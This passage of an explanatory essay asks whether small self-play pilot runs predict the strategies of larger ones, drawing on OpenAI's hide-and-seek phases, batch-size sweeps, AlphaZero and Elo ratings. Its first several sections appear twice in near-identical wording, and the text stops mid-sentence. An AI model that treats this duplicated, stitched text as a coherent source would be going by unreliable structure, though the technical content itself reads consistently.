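# Do small self-play runs predict the strategies that appear in larger ones?

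## Self-play, pilot runs and the two things one might forecast

Self-play trains a game-playing program against current or past copies of itself. Programs trained this way have beaten world champions at Go and the video game Dota 2, and some have developed strategies that nobody planned. Large self-play runs are expensive, so developers often begin with a smaller pilot run to learn what a larger one will do.

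How much a pilot run reveals about a larger one is disputable, because two well-known experiments seem to support opposite conclusions. *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) reports that when OpenAI trained agents to play hide-and-seek, runs with small batches never reached the later strategies. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) found that playing strength in the board game Hex rises so regularly with computation that small runs predict the strength of larger ones. The first study reduced batch size and looked at which strategies appeared, while the second reduced computation and measured playing strength.

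### Rewards and opponents

An agent is a program that observes a game, chooses actions and receives a numerical reward. A neural network turns each observation into a probability for every available action, and this mapping is the agent's policy. Reinforcement learning adjusts the network's parameters (the numbers inside it) so that actions that tended to precede high rewards become more probable. In a board game, the reward can be +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. In hide-and-seek, the hiders receive +1 at each time step when all of them are out of the seekers' sight and −1 otherwise, and the seekers receive the opposite. Neither team receives a reward for touching a box or a ramp, but the agents end up using both.

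*A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines self-play as agents interacting with copies or past versions of themselves. The mix of current and past versions varies. OpenAI Five, the Dota 2 system, played 80% of its games against its latest policy and 20% against older versions (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*). The older versions guard against forgetting, because an agent that practises only against its newest self can lose the ability to beat opponents it used to beat.

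The main attraction of self-play is that the opponent improves at the same pace as the learner. Plaat's textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) compares this to a school curriculum. A beginner plays another beginner, whose moves are easy to answer, and the problems get harder only as the learner gets better, so training proceeds in many small steps instead of one enormous one. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) provides some direct evidence for this effect in a card game. It compares agents that trained against their current selves with agents that trained only against a fixed program called Smart. Surprisingly, with one of the learning methods, the self-play agents scored 32.5% against Smart, while the agents that had trained only against Smart scored 29.9%. The gap is small, and the training budgets were limited.

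Opponents can get better at what they already do, but they can also start doing something else. In *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019) imagine Go as a solitaire game, in which a single player places black stones on a 19 × 19 grid to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge of the board, and after that there is nothing left to learn. When a second player adds white stones, every good plan by one side becomes a new problem for the other. Leibo and colleagues coined the word autocurriculum for the sequence of ever-new tasks that competing agents create for each other by changing how they play. Below, a phase is a period of training in which one strategy dominates until a counter-strategy appears.

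An autocurriculum may repeat old strategies instead of producing new ones. In rock-paper-scissors, paper beats rock, scissors beats paper, and rock beats scissors, so two agents that keep adapting to each other can cycle through the three moves forever. Leibo and colleagues point out that forgetting can cause similar cycles in richer games, because a strategy that died out early becomes effective again once the agents have forgotten how to counter it.

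### One update, and the size of a batch

Training is a long series of small updates to the network's parameters. For each update, the training program takes a batch of recorded experience and computes, for every item in it, the gradient, which is the direction in which the parameters should move to improve the objective. The program then averages the gradients and moves the parameters a short way along the average. The batch size is the amount of experience used in one update.

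The average is only an estimate, since another batch would have given a somewhat different one. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, write it as

G_est = (1/B) × (sum of the gradients of B samples)

and note that, for independent samples, its variance is proportional to 1/B. With a quarter of the batch the variance is four times as large and the typical error twice as large. A very small batch gives updates that are mostly noise. This need not be fatal, because the errors of many successive updates tend to cancel and the network still drifts the right way. One would therefore expect a small batch to make training slower in updates and leave the destination alone, which is why the hide-and-seek result needs explaining.

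Batch sizes are hard to compare across papers because the units differ. Baker and colleagues count chunks of 10 consecutive time steps. Their standard batch of 64,000 chunks holds 640,000 time steps, as many as in nearly 2,700 games of 240 steps each. At its peak, OpenAI Five used batches of 2,949,120 time steps. The chess program in the next paragraph used batches of 4,096 board positions.

### AlphaZero

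The board-game evidence comes from AlphaZero, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues applied to chess, shogi and Go in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). For each position, its network estimates the final result and assigns a probability to each legal move. A tree search explores continuations, favouring moves that the network rates highly and that the search has not yet visited often. How often the search visits each move gives a second set of probabilities, generally better than the network's own. The program uses the search's probabilities to pick moves for both sides until the game ends. Training then moves the network's probabilities towards those of the search, and its estimate of the result towards the actual result. As the network improves, so does the search, which gives the network better moves to imitate. The process starts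 from random play and uses no human games.

### What "small" can mean

A pilot run can be smaller than the real one along several axes of scale, meaning quantities that can grow separately, so calling it "small" is ambiguous. Berner and colleagues name three axes for OpenAI Five: batch size, network size and training time. By their own comparison with AlphaGo, the Go program that beat Lee Sedol in 2016, they used a batch 50 to 150 times as large, a network 20 times as large and a training time 25 times as long. Board games add two more axes, the size of the game and the amount of search behind each move. In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) trained AlphaZero agents on Connect Four and Pentago, varying the size of the network while keeping its number of layers fixed.

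| Axis of scale | What grows | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size | experience averaged into one update | 1 to 3 million time steps (Berner and colleagues) |
| Run length | number of updates or games | 700,000 updates (Silver and colleagues) |
| Network size | number of parameters | layers of 4 to 256 neurons (Neumann and Gros) |
| The game itself | board, world, number of objects or players | Hex boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 (Jones) |
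| Search per move | positions examined before moving | trees of 1 to 512 nodes when testing trained agents (Jones) |

Researchers often fold several of these into one figure, compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) spent on training. For AlphaZero, Neumann and Gros estimate it as

C = S × T × F × D

where S is the number of updates, T the number of simulated continuations per move, F the cost of running the network once, and D the number of new positions generated for each update. They leave out the cost of the updates themselves, which is tiny beside the cost of generating the games.

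The formula makes runs easy to compare, but runs with the same compute can differ in several ways. A run with a tenth of the compute might have a smaller network, use less search, or have stopped early, and there is no reason to assume that these three runs would play alike. The formula also leaves out batch size. Halving the batch and doubling the number of updates keeps the amount of experience the same, and the number of operations roughly the same, but makes the run smaller on one axis. A claim that small runs do or do not predict large ones is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the axis on which the runs are smaller.

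### Measuring strength

In a game against an opponent, the reward is a poor gauge of progress. Two copies of the same agent will split their games evenly whether both are hopeless or both are superb. Researchers get round this by playing agents from different runs, or from different moments of one run, against each other and fitting Elo ratings to the results. Elo is the rating system of chess federations, and the difference between two ratings predicts how the games between their holders will go. If agents A and B have ratings rA and rB, then

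expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((rB − rA)/400))

where a win counts 1, a draw one half and a loss 0.

There is an equivalent form that is easier to reason with. Give each agent a positive number g, its strength, such that r = 400 log10 g. Then 10^(r/400) is just g, the fraction in the formula turns into 1/(1 + gB/gA), and

expected score of A = gA / (gA + gB).

If A leads B by 150 points, the exponent is −150/400 = −0.375, and 10^(−0.375) is about 0.42, so A's expected score is 1/1.42, or about 70%. Equivalently, A is 10^0.375 ≈ 2.37 times as strong as B, and 2.37/3.37 is again about 70%. A lead of 400 points means ten times the strength and an expected score of 91%.

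Elo predictions depend only on the differences between ratings, so adding the same constant to every rating doesn't change them. An Elo rating is therefore meaningful only if its zero point is known. Jones sets perfect play at zero, which makes every weaker agent's rating negative. A more serious limitation, which Jones also describes, is that Elo assumes transitivity, meaning that if A is stronger than B and B is stronger than C, then A must be stronger than C by a predictable margin. Three agents that always play rock, paper and scissors respectively would all receive the same rating, so Elo would predict an even score for every pairing, even though one agent in each pairing always wins.

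### Strength forecasts and strategy forecasts

A strength forecast predicts how well a larger run will play, for example that "ten times the compute will bring 500 more Elo points". Anyone with the finished agents can check it by having them play. A strategy forecast predicts which strategies a larger run will use, in what order and when. A strength forecast does not determine which strategies will appear. Baker and colleagues note that Elo and similar ratings can show that a policy has improved on earlier ones, but not whether the improvement came from new adaptations or from refining old skills.

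Splitting the strategy forecast into four questions helps, because evidence that answers one may be useless for the others. Suppose the seekers in a hide-and-seek game could push a ramp against the hiders' shelter and climb in.

One might forecast whether a given phase will occur at all. If it occurs in a pilot run, that is a fair reason to expect it in a larger run of the same game. Its absence is much harder to interpret, since the pilot may have been too short, too noisy or unlucky.

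The order of the phases can sometimes be predicted by reasoning about the game, without training anything. Hiders have no reason to defend against ramps until seekers start using them, so ramp use should appear before the defence against it, if either appears.

A forecast of when a strategy will appear needs a unit. Researchers use games played, updates made or hours elapsed, and the choice matters because a larger batch can sharply cut the number of updates needed while hardly changing the number of games.

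I think the hardest of the four questions to answer by extrapolation is what the phase will consist of. One can plot how often agents move ramps and extend the curve, but only if someone has already thought to count ramp movements. The hide-and-seek team expected the ramp defence to be the last phase, but two more followed.

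## Self-play, pilot runs and the two things one might forecast

In self-play, a game-playing program trains against current or past copies of itself. Programs trained wholly or partly this way have beaten world champions at Go and the video game Dota 2, and some have developed strategies that nobody planned. Large self-play runs are expensive, so developers often begin with a pilot run, a smaller training run used to predict what a larger one will do.

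It is unclear how much a pilot run can predict, because the results of two well-known experiments seem to conflict. *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) reported that when OpenAI trained agents to play hide-and-seek, runs with small batches never reached the later strategies. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) found that playing strength in the board game Hex rises so regularly with computation that small runs predict the strength of larger ones. However, the first study reduced batch size and recorded which strategies appeared, while the second reduced computation and measured playing strength.

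### Rewards and opponents

An agent is a program that observes a game, chooses actions and receives a numerical reward. A neural network turns each observation into a probability for every available action, and this mapping is the agent's policy. Reinforcement learning adjusts the network's parameters (the numbers inside it) so that actions that tended to precede high rewards become more probable. In a board game, the reward can be +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. In hide-and-seek, the hiders receive +1 at each time step if they are all out of the seekers' sight and −1 otherwise, and the seekers receive the opposite. Neither team receives any reward for touching a box or a ramp, although the agents end up using both.

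*A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines self-play as agents interacting with copies or past versions of themselves. The mix of current and past versions varies. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI Five, the Dota 2 system, played its latest policy against itself in 80% of games and against older versions in the other 20%. Including older versions guards against forgetting, because an agent that practises only against its newest self can lose the ability to beat opponents it used to beat.

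The main attraction of self-play is that the opponent improves at the same pace as the learner. Plaat (2026) compares this to a school curriculum in the textbook *Learning to Play*. A beginner plays another beginner, and the problems get harder only as the learner improves, so training proceeds in many small steps instead of one enormous one. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) provides some direct evidence for the effect in a card game. It compares agents that trained against their current selves with agents that trained only against a fixed program called Smart. With one of the learning methods, the self-play agents did better even against Smart, scoring 32.5% to the other agents' 29.9%, though the gap is small and the training budgets were limited.

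Opponents can switch to a new strategy as well as improve at their current one. Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, imagine Go as a solitaire game in which a single player places black stones on a 19 × 19 grid to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge of the board, and after that there is nothing left to learn. With a second player placing white stones, every good plan by one side becomes a new problem for the other. This is called an autocurriculum, a series of new tasks that competing agents keep creating for each other by changing how they play. Below, "phase" means a period of training in which one strategy dominates until a counter-strategy appears.

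An autocurriculum is not guaranteed to produce progress. In rock-paper-scissors, paper beats rock, scissors beats paper, and rock beats scissors, so two agents that keep adapting to each other can cycle through the three moves forever. Leibo and colleagues point out that forgetting can cause the same cycling in more complex games, because a strategy that disappeared early on becomes effective again once the current agents can no longer counter it.

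### One update, and the size of a batch

Training consists of a long series of small corrections to the network's parameters, called updates. For each update, the training program takes a batch of recorded experience and computes a gradient for every item in it, which is the direction the parameters should move to improve the objective. The program then averages the gradients and moves the parameters a short way in that direction. The batch size is the amount of experience used in one update.

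The average is only an estimate, since another batch would have given a somewhat different one. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, write it as

G_est = (1/B) × (sum of the gradients of B samples)

and note that, for independent samples, its variance is proportional to 1/B. With a quarter of the batch the variance is four times as large and the typical error twice as large. A very small batch gives updates that are mostly noise. This need not be fatal, because the errors of many successive updates tend to cancel and the network still drifts the right way. One would therefore expect a small batch to mean more updates on the way to the same result, which is why the hide-and-seek finding needs explaining.

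Batch sizes are hard to compare across papers because the units differ. Baker and colleagues count chunks of 10 consecutive time steps, so their standard batch of 64,000 chunks holds 640,000 time steps, equivalent to nearly 2,700 games of 240 steps each. Berner and colleagues count single time steps, and OpenAI Five's batch size peaked at 2,949,120.

### AlphaZero

The board-game evidence comes from AlphaZero, an algorithm applied to chess, shogi and Go in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017). Its network takes a position and outputs a probability for each legal move and an estimate of the final result. A tree search then explores possible continuations, favouring moves that the network rates highly and that the search has not yet visited often. The number of visits to each move determines a new set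 of probabilities, generally better than the network's own. The program picks moves for both sides in this way until the game ends. Training then moves the network's move probabilities towards those of the search, and its estimate of the result towards the actual result. The improved network makes the search better, which in turn gives the network better moves to imitate. This process starts from random play and uses no human games.

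### What "small" can mean

A pilot run can be smaller than the real one along several axes of scale. Berner and colleagues name three for OpenAI Five: batch size, network size and training time. They report using a batch 50 to 150 times as large, a network 20 times as large and a training time 25 times as long as those of AlphaGo, the Go program that beat Lee Sedol in 2016. Board-game studies add two more axes, the size of the game and the amount of search behind each move. In one such study, *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) trained AlphaZero agents on Connect Four and Pentago.

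| Axis of scale | What grows | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size | experience averaged into one update | 1 to 3 million time steps (Berner and colleagues) |
| Run length | number of updates or games | 700,000 updates (Silver and colleagues) |
| Network size | number of parameters | layers of 4 to 256 neurons (Neumann and Gros) |
| The game itself | board, world, number of objects or players | Hex boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 (Jones) |
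| Search per move | positions examined before moving | trees of 1 to 512 nodes when testing trained agents (Jones) |

Researchers often fold several of these into one figure, compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) spent on training. For AlphaZero, Neumann and Gros estimate it as

C = S × T × F × D

where S is the number of updates, T the number of simulated continuations per move, F the cost of running the network once, and D the number of new positions generated for each update. They leave out the cost of the updates themselves, which is tiny beside the cost of generating the games.

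The formula is convenient, but it doesn't show how a run was made smaller. A run with a tenth of the compute might have a smaller network, use less search, or have stopped early, and there is no reason to assume that these three runs would play alike. The formula also leaves out batch size. Someone who halves the batch and doubles the number of updates can process the same amount of experience with roughly the same number of operations, but the run is still smaller on one axis. A claim that small runs do or do not predict large ones is therefore incomplete until it specifies the axis.

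### Measuring strength

In a game against an opponent, the reward is a poor gauge of progress. Two copies of the same agent will split their games evenly whether both are hopeless or both are superb. Researchers get round this by playing agents from different runs, or from different moments of one run, against each other and fitting Elo ratings to the results. Elo is the rating system of chess federations, and the difference between two ratings predicts how the games between their holders will go. If agents A and B have ratings rA and rB, then

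expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((rB − rA)/400))

where a win counts 1, a draw one half and a loss 0.

An equivalent form is easier to reason with. Give each agent a positive number g, its strength, such that r = 400 log10 g. Then 10^(r/400) is just g, the right-hand side becomes 1/(1 + gB/gA), and

expected score of A = gA / (gA + gB).

If A leads B by 150 points, the exponent is −150/400 = −0.375. Since 10^(−0.375) is about 0.42, A's expected score is 1/1.42, or about 70%. Equivalently, A is 10^0.375 ≈ 2.37 times as strong as B, which gives the same expected score, 2.37/3.37. With a lead of 400 points, A is ten times as strong as B and has an expected score of 91%.

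Elo predictions depend only on the differences between ratings, so adding the same constant to every rating changes none of them. A single Elo rating therefore means little without its zero point. Jones sets perfect play at zero, which gives weaker agents negative ratings. Jones also describes a more serious limitation. Elo assumes that strength is transitive, so if A is stronger than B and B is stronger than C, then A must be stronger than C. Three agents that always play rock, paper and scissors respectively would all receive the same rating, and Elo would predict an even score for every pairing, although the same agent wins each pairing every time.

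### Strength forecasts and strategy forecasts

A strength forecast is a prediction of how well a larger run will play, for example that ten times the compute will bring 200 more Elo points. Anyone with the finished agents can check it by having them play. A strategy forecast is a prediction of which strategies a larger run will use, in what order and when. Even an exactly correct strength forecast does not show which strategies will appear. Elo and similar ratings can show that a policy has improved on earlier ones, but, as Baker and colleagues observe, they don't show whether the improvement came from new adaptations or from improving old skills.

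The strategy forecast is easier to assess as four separate questions, because evidence that settles one may be useless for the others. Suppose the seekers in a game of hide-and-seek could push a ramp against the hiders' shelter and climb in.

One might forecast whether this phase will occur at all. If it occurs in a pilot run, that is a fair reason to expect it in a larger run of the same game. Its absence from a pilot is much harder to interpret, because the run may have been too short, too noisy or unlucky.

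One can sometimes predict the order of the phases by reasoning about the game, without training anything. Hiders gain nothing by defending against ramps before seekers start using them, so the seekers' use of ramps should appear before the hiders' defence, if either appears.

A forecast of when a strategy will appear needs a unit, such as games played, updates made or hours elapsed. The unit matters because a larger batch can sharply cut the number of updates while hardly changing the number of games.

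What the phase will consist of is probably the hardest of the four questions for any method that extrapolates. Researchers can plot how often agents move ramps and extend the curve, but only if they have already thought to count ramp movements. Baker and colleagues expected the defence against ramps to be the last phase, and were surprised when two more followed.

Developers want to predict the outcome of a large run because they can seldom afford to repeat it. OpenAI Five trained over ten months and used about 770 petaflop/s-days of compute, and Berner and colleagues say the expense of each experiment kept them from investigating every detail of their system. Language model developers now face the same pressure. According to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), reinforcement learning has become central to training these models, and its compute budgets are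 rising rapidly. That study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours.

Developers, though, usually use pilot runs to forecast how strong an agent will be. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026) lists three questions to settle before a large run: the best performance it can reach, how to divide the compute between network size and data, and which training settings to use. The list leaves out what the agent will do, which can matter a great deal to whoever is paying for the run. Some of the hiders in OpenAI's experiment exploited a weakness in the simulated world to run out of it, shielding themselves with boxes as they went. A developer who sees that in a pilot run can repair the simulator before the large run, but a forecast of the hiders' Elo rating would not have revealed the problem.

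## Six phases of hide-and-seek and the batch sizes that stopped short

The main evidence that a small run can miss strategies comes from OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment, in which agents went through six phases over nearly 500 million games. Runs with small batches never reached the fourth phase. Even a run with the full batch would have missed the fifth and sixth if the researchers had stopped it when they suspected that the agents would find no more new strategies.

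### The arena and the rules

The game takes place in a physics simulator. Baker and colleagues fill each arena with one to three hiders, one to three seekers, three to nine movable boxes, two movable ramps and a random arrangement of fixed walls and rooms. An agent that goes outside an 18-metre square receives a penalty of −10.

Each agent is a sphere with three kinds of action, which it can combine at every time step. It can move by applying a force to itself and turn by applying a torque. It can grab the nearest object, which stays attached until the agent lets go. It can also lock an object in place, and only its own team can then unlock it. An agent observes the positions and velocities of other agents and objects only when they are within a 135-degree cone in front of it and nothing blocks its view. Thirty range sensors around its body measure the distance to nearby surfaces.

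An episode, or one complete game, lasts 240 time steps. For the first 96 steps (40%), the seekers cannot move and nobody receives any reward. The hiders can use this preparation period to run away or rearrange the objects. The +1 and −1 rewards for hiding and seeking apply only to the remaining 144 steps, so a hider's total lies between −144 and +144, not counting the penalty. Every hider receives −1 on any step when at least one of them is visible to the seekers, so hiders do better if they build a shelter large enough for all of them.

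All hiders and seekers share the parameters of one policy network, but each acts on its own observations and memory. Training uses Proximal Policy Optimization, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far one update can change the policy. A second network, the critic, estimates how much reward is still to come, and this estimate is used to calculate whether an action turned out better than expected. The critic has access to the full state of the arena, including what the agents cannot see, but it is used only during training. Baker and colleagues ran the main experiment three times with different random seeds (the numbers that determine the chance events in a run) and plotted the average.

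### The six phases

In the first phase, the seekers chase and the hiders run away, both rather clumsily. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders begin to build. They push boxes together or against existing walls during the preparation period and lock them, so the seekers face a closed shelter when they start to move. After another 75 million episodes, the seekers learn to push a ramp up to the shelter, climb it and jump in. Within 10 million more, the hiders learn to drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there before building. The seekers can't move or unlock ramps that the hiders have locked.

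No new phase begins for the next 270 million episodes. Then, at about 380 million, the seekers learn to use the locked ramps. They bring a box to a ramp, climb the ramp, get onto the box and ride it to the shelter. The team named this box surfing. The hiders eventually respond by locking all the boxes before they build. According to Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, this last strategy emerged after 458 million games.

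| Phase | Who changes strategy | New strategy | Appears after (million episodes) | Wait since previous phase (million episodes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | both teams | running and chasing | start | none |
| 2 | hiders | building shelters | 25 | 25 |
| 3 | seekers | climbing in by ramp | 100 | 75 |
| 4 | hiders | locking the ramps away | 110 | 10 |
| 5 | seekers | box surfing | 380 | 270 |
| 6 | hiders | locking all the boxes | 458 | 78 |

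These figures are approximate, and Quanta Magazine puts box surfing at almost 390 million games. Small corrections would make little difference because the waits are so uneven. The first three waits (25, 75 and 10 million episodes) give no reason to expect a fourth of 270 million.

The order of the phases is easier to explain than their timing. Seekers don't need ramps until there are shelters to climb into, and hiders have no reason to defend against ramps before seekers use them. Box surfing is a roundabout way to enter a shelter, and it is useful only when seekers can no longer bring a ramp to the wall.

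There is some evidence that the sequence does not depend on one training setup. When Baker and colleagues gave each agent its own policy parameters, all six phases still appeared, although the agents needed more episodes. *SRL* (Mei, Fu and colleagues, 2023) reports the first four phases from a run of the same game with the same network and training settings on a different software system. Yi Wu worked on both experiments. *SRL* does not describe box surfing or give a time for it, so the evidence for the last two phases is thinner. Later work such as *AgentGarten* (2026) still uses the sequence as a reference point, comparing a pretrained agent's strategies with the 2019 milestones.

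### Why a seeker can ride a box

A person standing on a crate cannot drive it across the floor by pushing on it. When the person's feet push the crate backwards, the crate pushes the feet forwards with equal force, so the two forces cancel for the person and crate together. Moving both requires a push from outside, for example from somebody on the floor.

In the hide-and-seek simulator, the movement action supplies this outside push. It applies a force directly to the agent's body, so an agent in mid-air or on top of a box can accelerate sideways as easily as one on the floor. The grab action attaches the agent to the closest object. If a seeker stands on a box, grabs it and then moves, the force on the seeker drags the box along.

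The seeker still needs a ramp to get onto the box, because the boxes are too high to climb. The hiders had locked the ramps to stop seekers from bringing one to the shelter, but a seeker can still walk up a locked ramp, so the seekers brought a box to the ramp. Once on top, a seeker can ride the box to the shelter, and can look over walls on the way or jump in on arrival.

Box surfing surprised the people who wrote the simulator's rules, although everything it required was there from the start. OpenAI acknowledges in its blog post that the team did not know the environment supported some of the strategies. To predict box surfing from the rules, someone would have had to notice that the movement force works off the ground, that grabbing works from on top of an object and that a locked ramp remains climbable, and then ask what a seeker could do with all three. Each of these facts is unremarkable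 by itself. The agents also exploited other accidents of the physics. Thor Benson (2019) describes in *Inverse* how agents removed ramps from the game by pushing them through the outer walls at certain angles.

### The batch-size sweep

Baker and colleagues varied the batch size to find out how much the scale of training mattered, and recorded how long the agents took to reach phase 4, the ramp defence. Their default setup, with a batch of 64,000 chunks and a model with 1.6 million parameters, reached phase 4 after 132.3 million episodes and 34 hours of training. At 240 steps per episode, that is nearly 32 billion time steps.

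| Batch size (chunks) | Batch size (time steps) | Did the runs reach phase 4? |
|---|---|---|
| 128,000 | 1,280,000 | yes, in less time than the default |
| 64,000 (default) | 640,000 | yes, after 132.3 million episodes and 34 hours |
| 32,000 | 320,000 | yes, after a similar number of episodes but more hours |
| 16,000 | 160,000 | no |
| 8,000 | 80,000 | no |

Between 32,000 and 128,000 chunks, the batch size strongly affected how many hours the agents took to reach phase 4 but barely affected how many episodes they needed. This makes sense if the agents need a roughly fixed amount of experience to get there. A larger batch covers that experience in fewer updates, which takes less time if there are enough machines to generate the games in parallel.

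The pattern breaks below 32,000. With a batch of 16,000, the agents did not reach the same phase. The results for 128,000, 64,000 and 32,000 alone would reasonably have led someone to predict that they would, with slightly more episodes and considerably more hours. The next section discusses why a smaller batch might have this effect.

The two published accounts describe the failure differently. In the paper, Baker and colleagues write that the runs with batches of 16,000 and 8,000 "never converged". According to OpenAI's blog post, those runs did not reach phase 4 "in the allotted number of episodes". The paper's wording suggests that the small-batch runs were incapable of reaching phase 4, whereas the blog post's wording means they may have just been slow and run out of time. Neither account gives the number of episodes allotted.

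The blog post's wording is probably the safer guide. It uses "convergence" for the point at which a run reaches phase 4. If the paper uses the word in the same sense, "never converged" means only that the runs ended before reaching phase 4. No finite run could show that they never would. On this reading, runs with a batch size of 16,000 might have reached the ramp defence after 300 million episodes, after a billion, or not at all.

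The two readings have similar consequences for somebody planning a pilot run. If small batches make phase 4 impossible, the pilot run will never show it. If they only delay it, the pilot run can show it by playing many more games, but then it saves much less. Even for the same number of games, a smaller batch doesn't save much computation. It mainly reduces the number of machines that have to work at once. In the reproduction by Mei and colleagues, a batch of 320,000 time steps occupied four A100 GPUs for the updates, and they scaled the hardware with the batch, up to 32 GPUs and more than 15,000 processor cores.

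Mei and colleagues also write that observing the sequence of phases requires an extremely large batch, such as 320,000 time steps. This equals 32,000 chunks, the smallest size that worked in 2019. Mei and colleagues used no smaller batch when they scaled the game, so their runs confirm that batches of this size and above are sufficient but provide no new evidence that smaller ones fail.

The reproduction does show that the timings depend on more than the game and the batch size. With the same training settings, Mei and colleagues reached the ramp defence up to five times faster than the original experiment, and their fastest setup also needed fewer episodes. They attribute part of the improvement to fresher data. In a large distributed system, the policy may change before a recorded game reaches the program that computes the updates, and learning from outdated games is less efficient. A pilot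 run on one system may therefore give a poor estimate of when a phase will appear on another, even with the same algorithm settings.

The original paper gives two different figures for when the ramp defence appears. Its timings of the individual phases put it at about 110 million episodes, a sixth less than the 132.3 million in the batch-size experiment. Perhaps one figure refers to the first signs of the behaviour and the other to its becoming routine. Either way, forecasts of when a phase will appear need to define "appear", and such a large discrepancy for the same setup suggests that we should not expect them to be very precise.

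### What the sweep did not measure

The sweep measured only the time to phase 4, so it does not show which batch sizes are large enough for box surfing. The default of 64,000 evidently is, since the main experiment produced all six phases. A batch size of 32,000 was nearly as good as the default at reaching phase 4, but whether it is large enough for box surfing is unknown. Inferring success at phase 5 from success at phase 4 could be a mistake, as it would have been to infer from the good results at 32,000 that 16,000 would work.

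The runs with batch sizes of 16,000 and 8,000 very probably would not have produced box surfing within the same number of episodes. Seekers learned to surf in response to hiders locking the ramps away, which the hiders in the small-batch runs never learned to do. While a seeker can still carry a ramp to the shelter, it has little reason to learn a longer, harder route. This is an inference from the logic of the game, not a measurement, but it points to a general problem with pilot runs of an autocurriculum. Each phase creates the conditions for the next, so a pilot run stuck at one phase gives no information about later phases.

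Neither account gives the phase that the small-batch runs reached. They may have stopped at shelters or at ramp use, or they may never have got past running and chasing. How useful a pilot run is depends on how far it gets. A run that reaches phase 3 correctly predicts half of the six phases and gives the developer a fair idea of the game the agents are playing. If the run ends with agents chasing each other around the boxes, it would wrongly suggest that the objects in the arena are irrelevant.

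### Stopping a full-batch run too early

A pilot run with the full batch can also miss a phase if it is too short. Baker and colleagues believed that the ramp defence would be the last phase, because the hiders seemed to have taken away the seekers' only tool. Quanta Magazine reported that the first four phases had not surprised the team, and that after the fourth they suspected the program would produce no new strategies. Bowen Baker, the lead researcher, told Benson that box surfing was probably what surprised them most.

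If the team had stopped there and treated the result as a pilot for a longer run, the pilot would have had the right batch size, network and game. It would also have confirmed what the researchers already expected, making them more confident in a wrong forecast. The agents had found the strategies the designers could think of, so it was natural to conclude that there were no others.

Two sensible stopping rules would have ended training well before the seekers learned to box surf. The first is to stop when the agents have gone longer without a new phase than they ever had before. The longest wait up to phase 4 was 75 million episodes, so this rule would have ended training at about 185 million, less than halfway to box surfing. A more cautious rule, to train for twice as long as it took to reach phase 4, would have ended it at around 220 million. Even a pilot run of 375 million episodes,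 three quarters of a full run of 500 million, would have ended just before box surfing appeared.

With the default setup, the agents played 132.3 million episodes in 34 hours, or about 3.9 million an hour. At that rate, box surfing would have appeared after roughly 98 hours, and the experiment would have ended after a little over five days. This fits what Baker told Benson, which was that the games took five days, with around 4,000 of them running in parallel.

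A run may show no new strategy because it stopped too early or because its batch was too small, and the two problems need different remedies. If a full-batch run has reached a plateau, more training might reveal the next phase. The published results do not show whether more training would help a run with a batch of 16,000. A developer who sees only the plateau cannot tell the two cases apart without running a longer or larger experiment, which the pilot run was meant to avoid.

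### New phases that the reward did not mark

The reward curve might reveal a new phase, or at least the beginning of one. The two teams receive opposite rewards, so if the seekers discover a way into the shelter, their reward should rise and the hiders' should fall. If the hiders find a defence, both trends should reverse.

A new strategy does not always reverse a falling reward. In Baker and colleagues' experiment, the hiders' reward kept falling even after they discovered that they could prevent surfing by locking every box. The researchers suggest that teams of one or two hiders often lack the time to do this. An arena can contain nine boxes, and with only 96 steps of preparation, a lone hider would have fewer than 11 steps to reach and lock each one, even if it built nothing. Larger teams can share the work, and teams of two and three hiders locked 25% and 36% more boxes than a single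 hider. On average, the defence was not effective enough to reverse the trend, so someone watching only the reward would have had no reason to think that the hiders had learned anything.

Baker and colleagues also tracked the farthest that any box or ramp moved during a game and how many of each the agents had locked, with separate figures for the preparation period. Several phases show up clearly in these statistics. Hiders move and lock many more boxes during preparation when they learn to build shelters, and ramps move more during the main part of the game when seekers learn to climb them. Box surfing, however, only slightly increased box movement after the preparation period. The team could recognise what that increase meant because they could also watch the seekers riding on boxes.

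## Why a smaller batch can stop an agent from reaching a later phase

In hide-and-seek, agents trained with batches of 32,000 chunks learned the ramp defence, but agents trained with batches of 16,000 did not learn it in the episodes allowed. The standard theory of batch size explains why small batches slow training, but it predicts that 16,000 chunks should have been enough, so something else must have kept those agents from learning the defence. The most likely cause, though unproven, is a learning rate that suited only the larger batches.

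### The gradient noise scale

If a training program could average over all the experience that the current policy might generate, it would obtain the true gradient, G. A batch gives only an estimate of G, and McCandlish and colleagues compare the error in that estimate with G itself. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the gradients from single examples. Its trace, tr(Σ), is the sum of the variances of all the gradient's components, which equals the average squared distance between one example's gradient and G. Averaging B independent examples divides this by B, so

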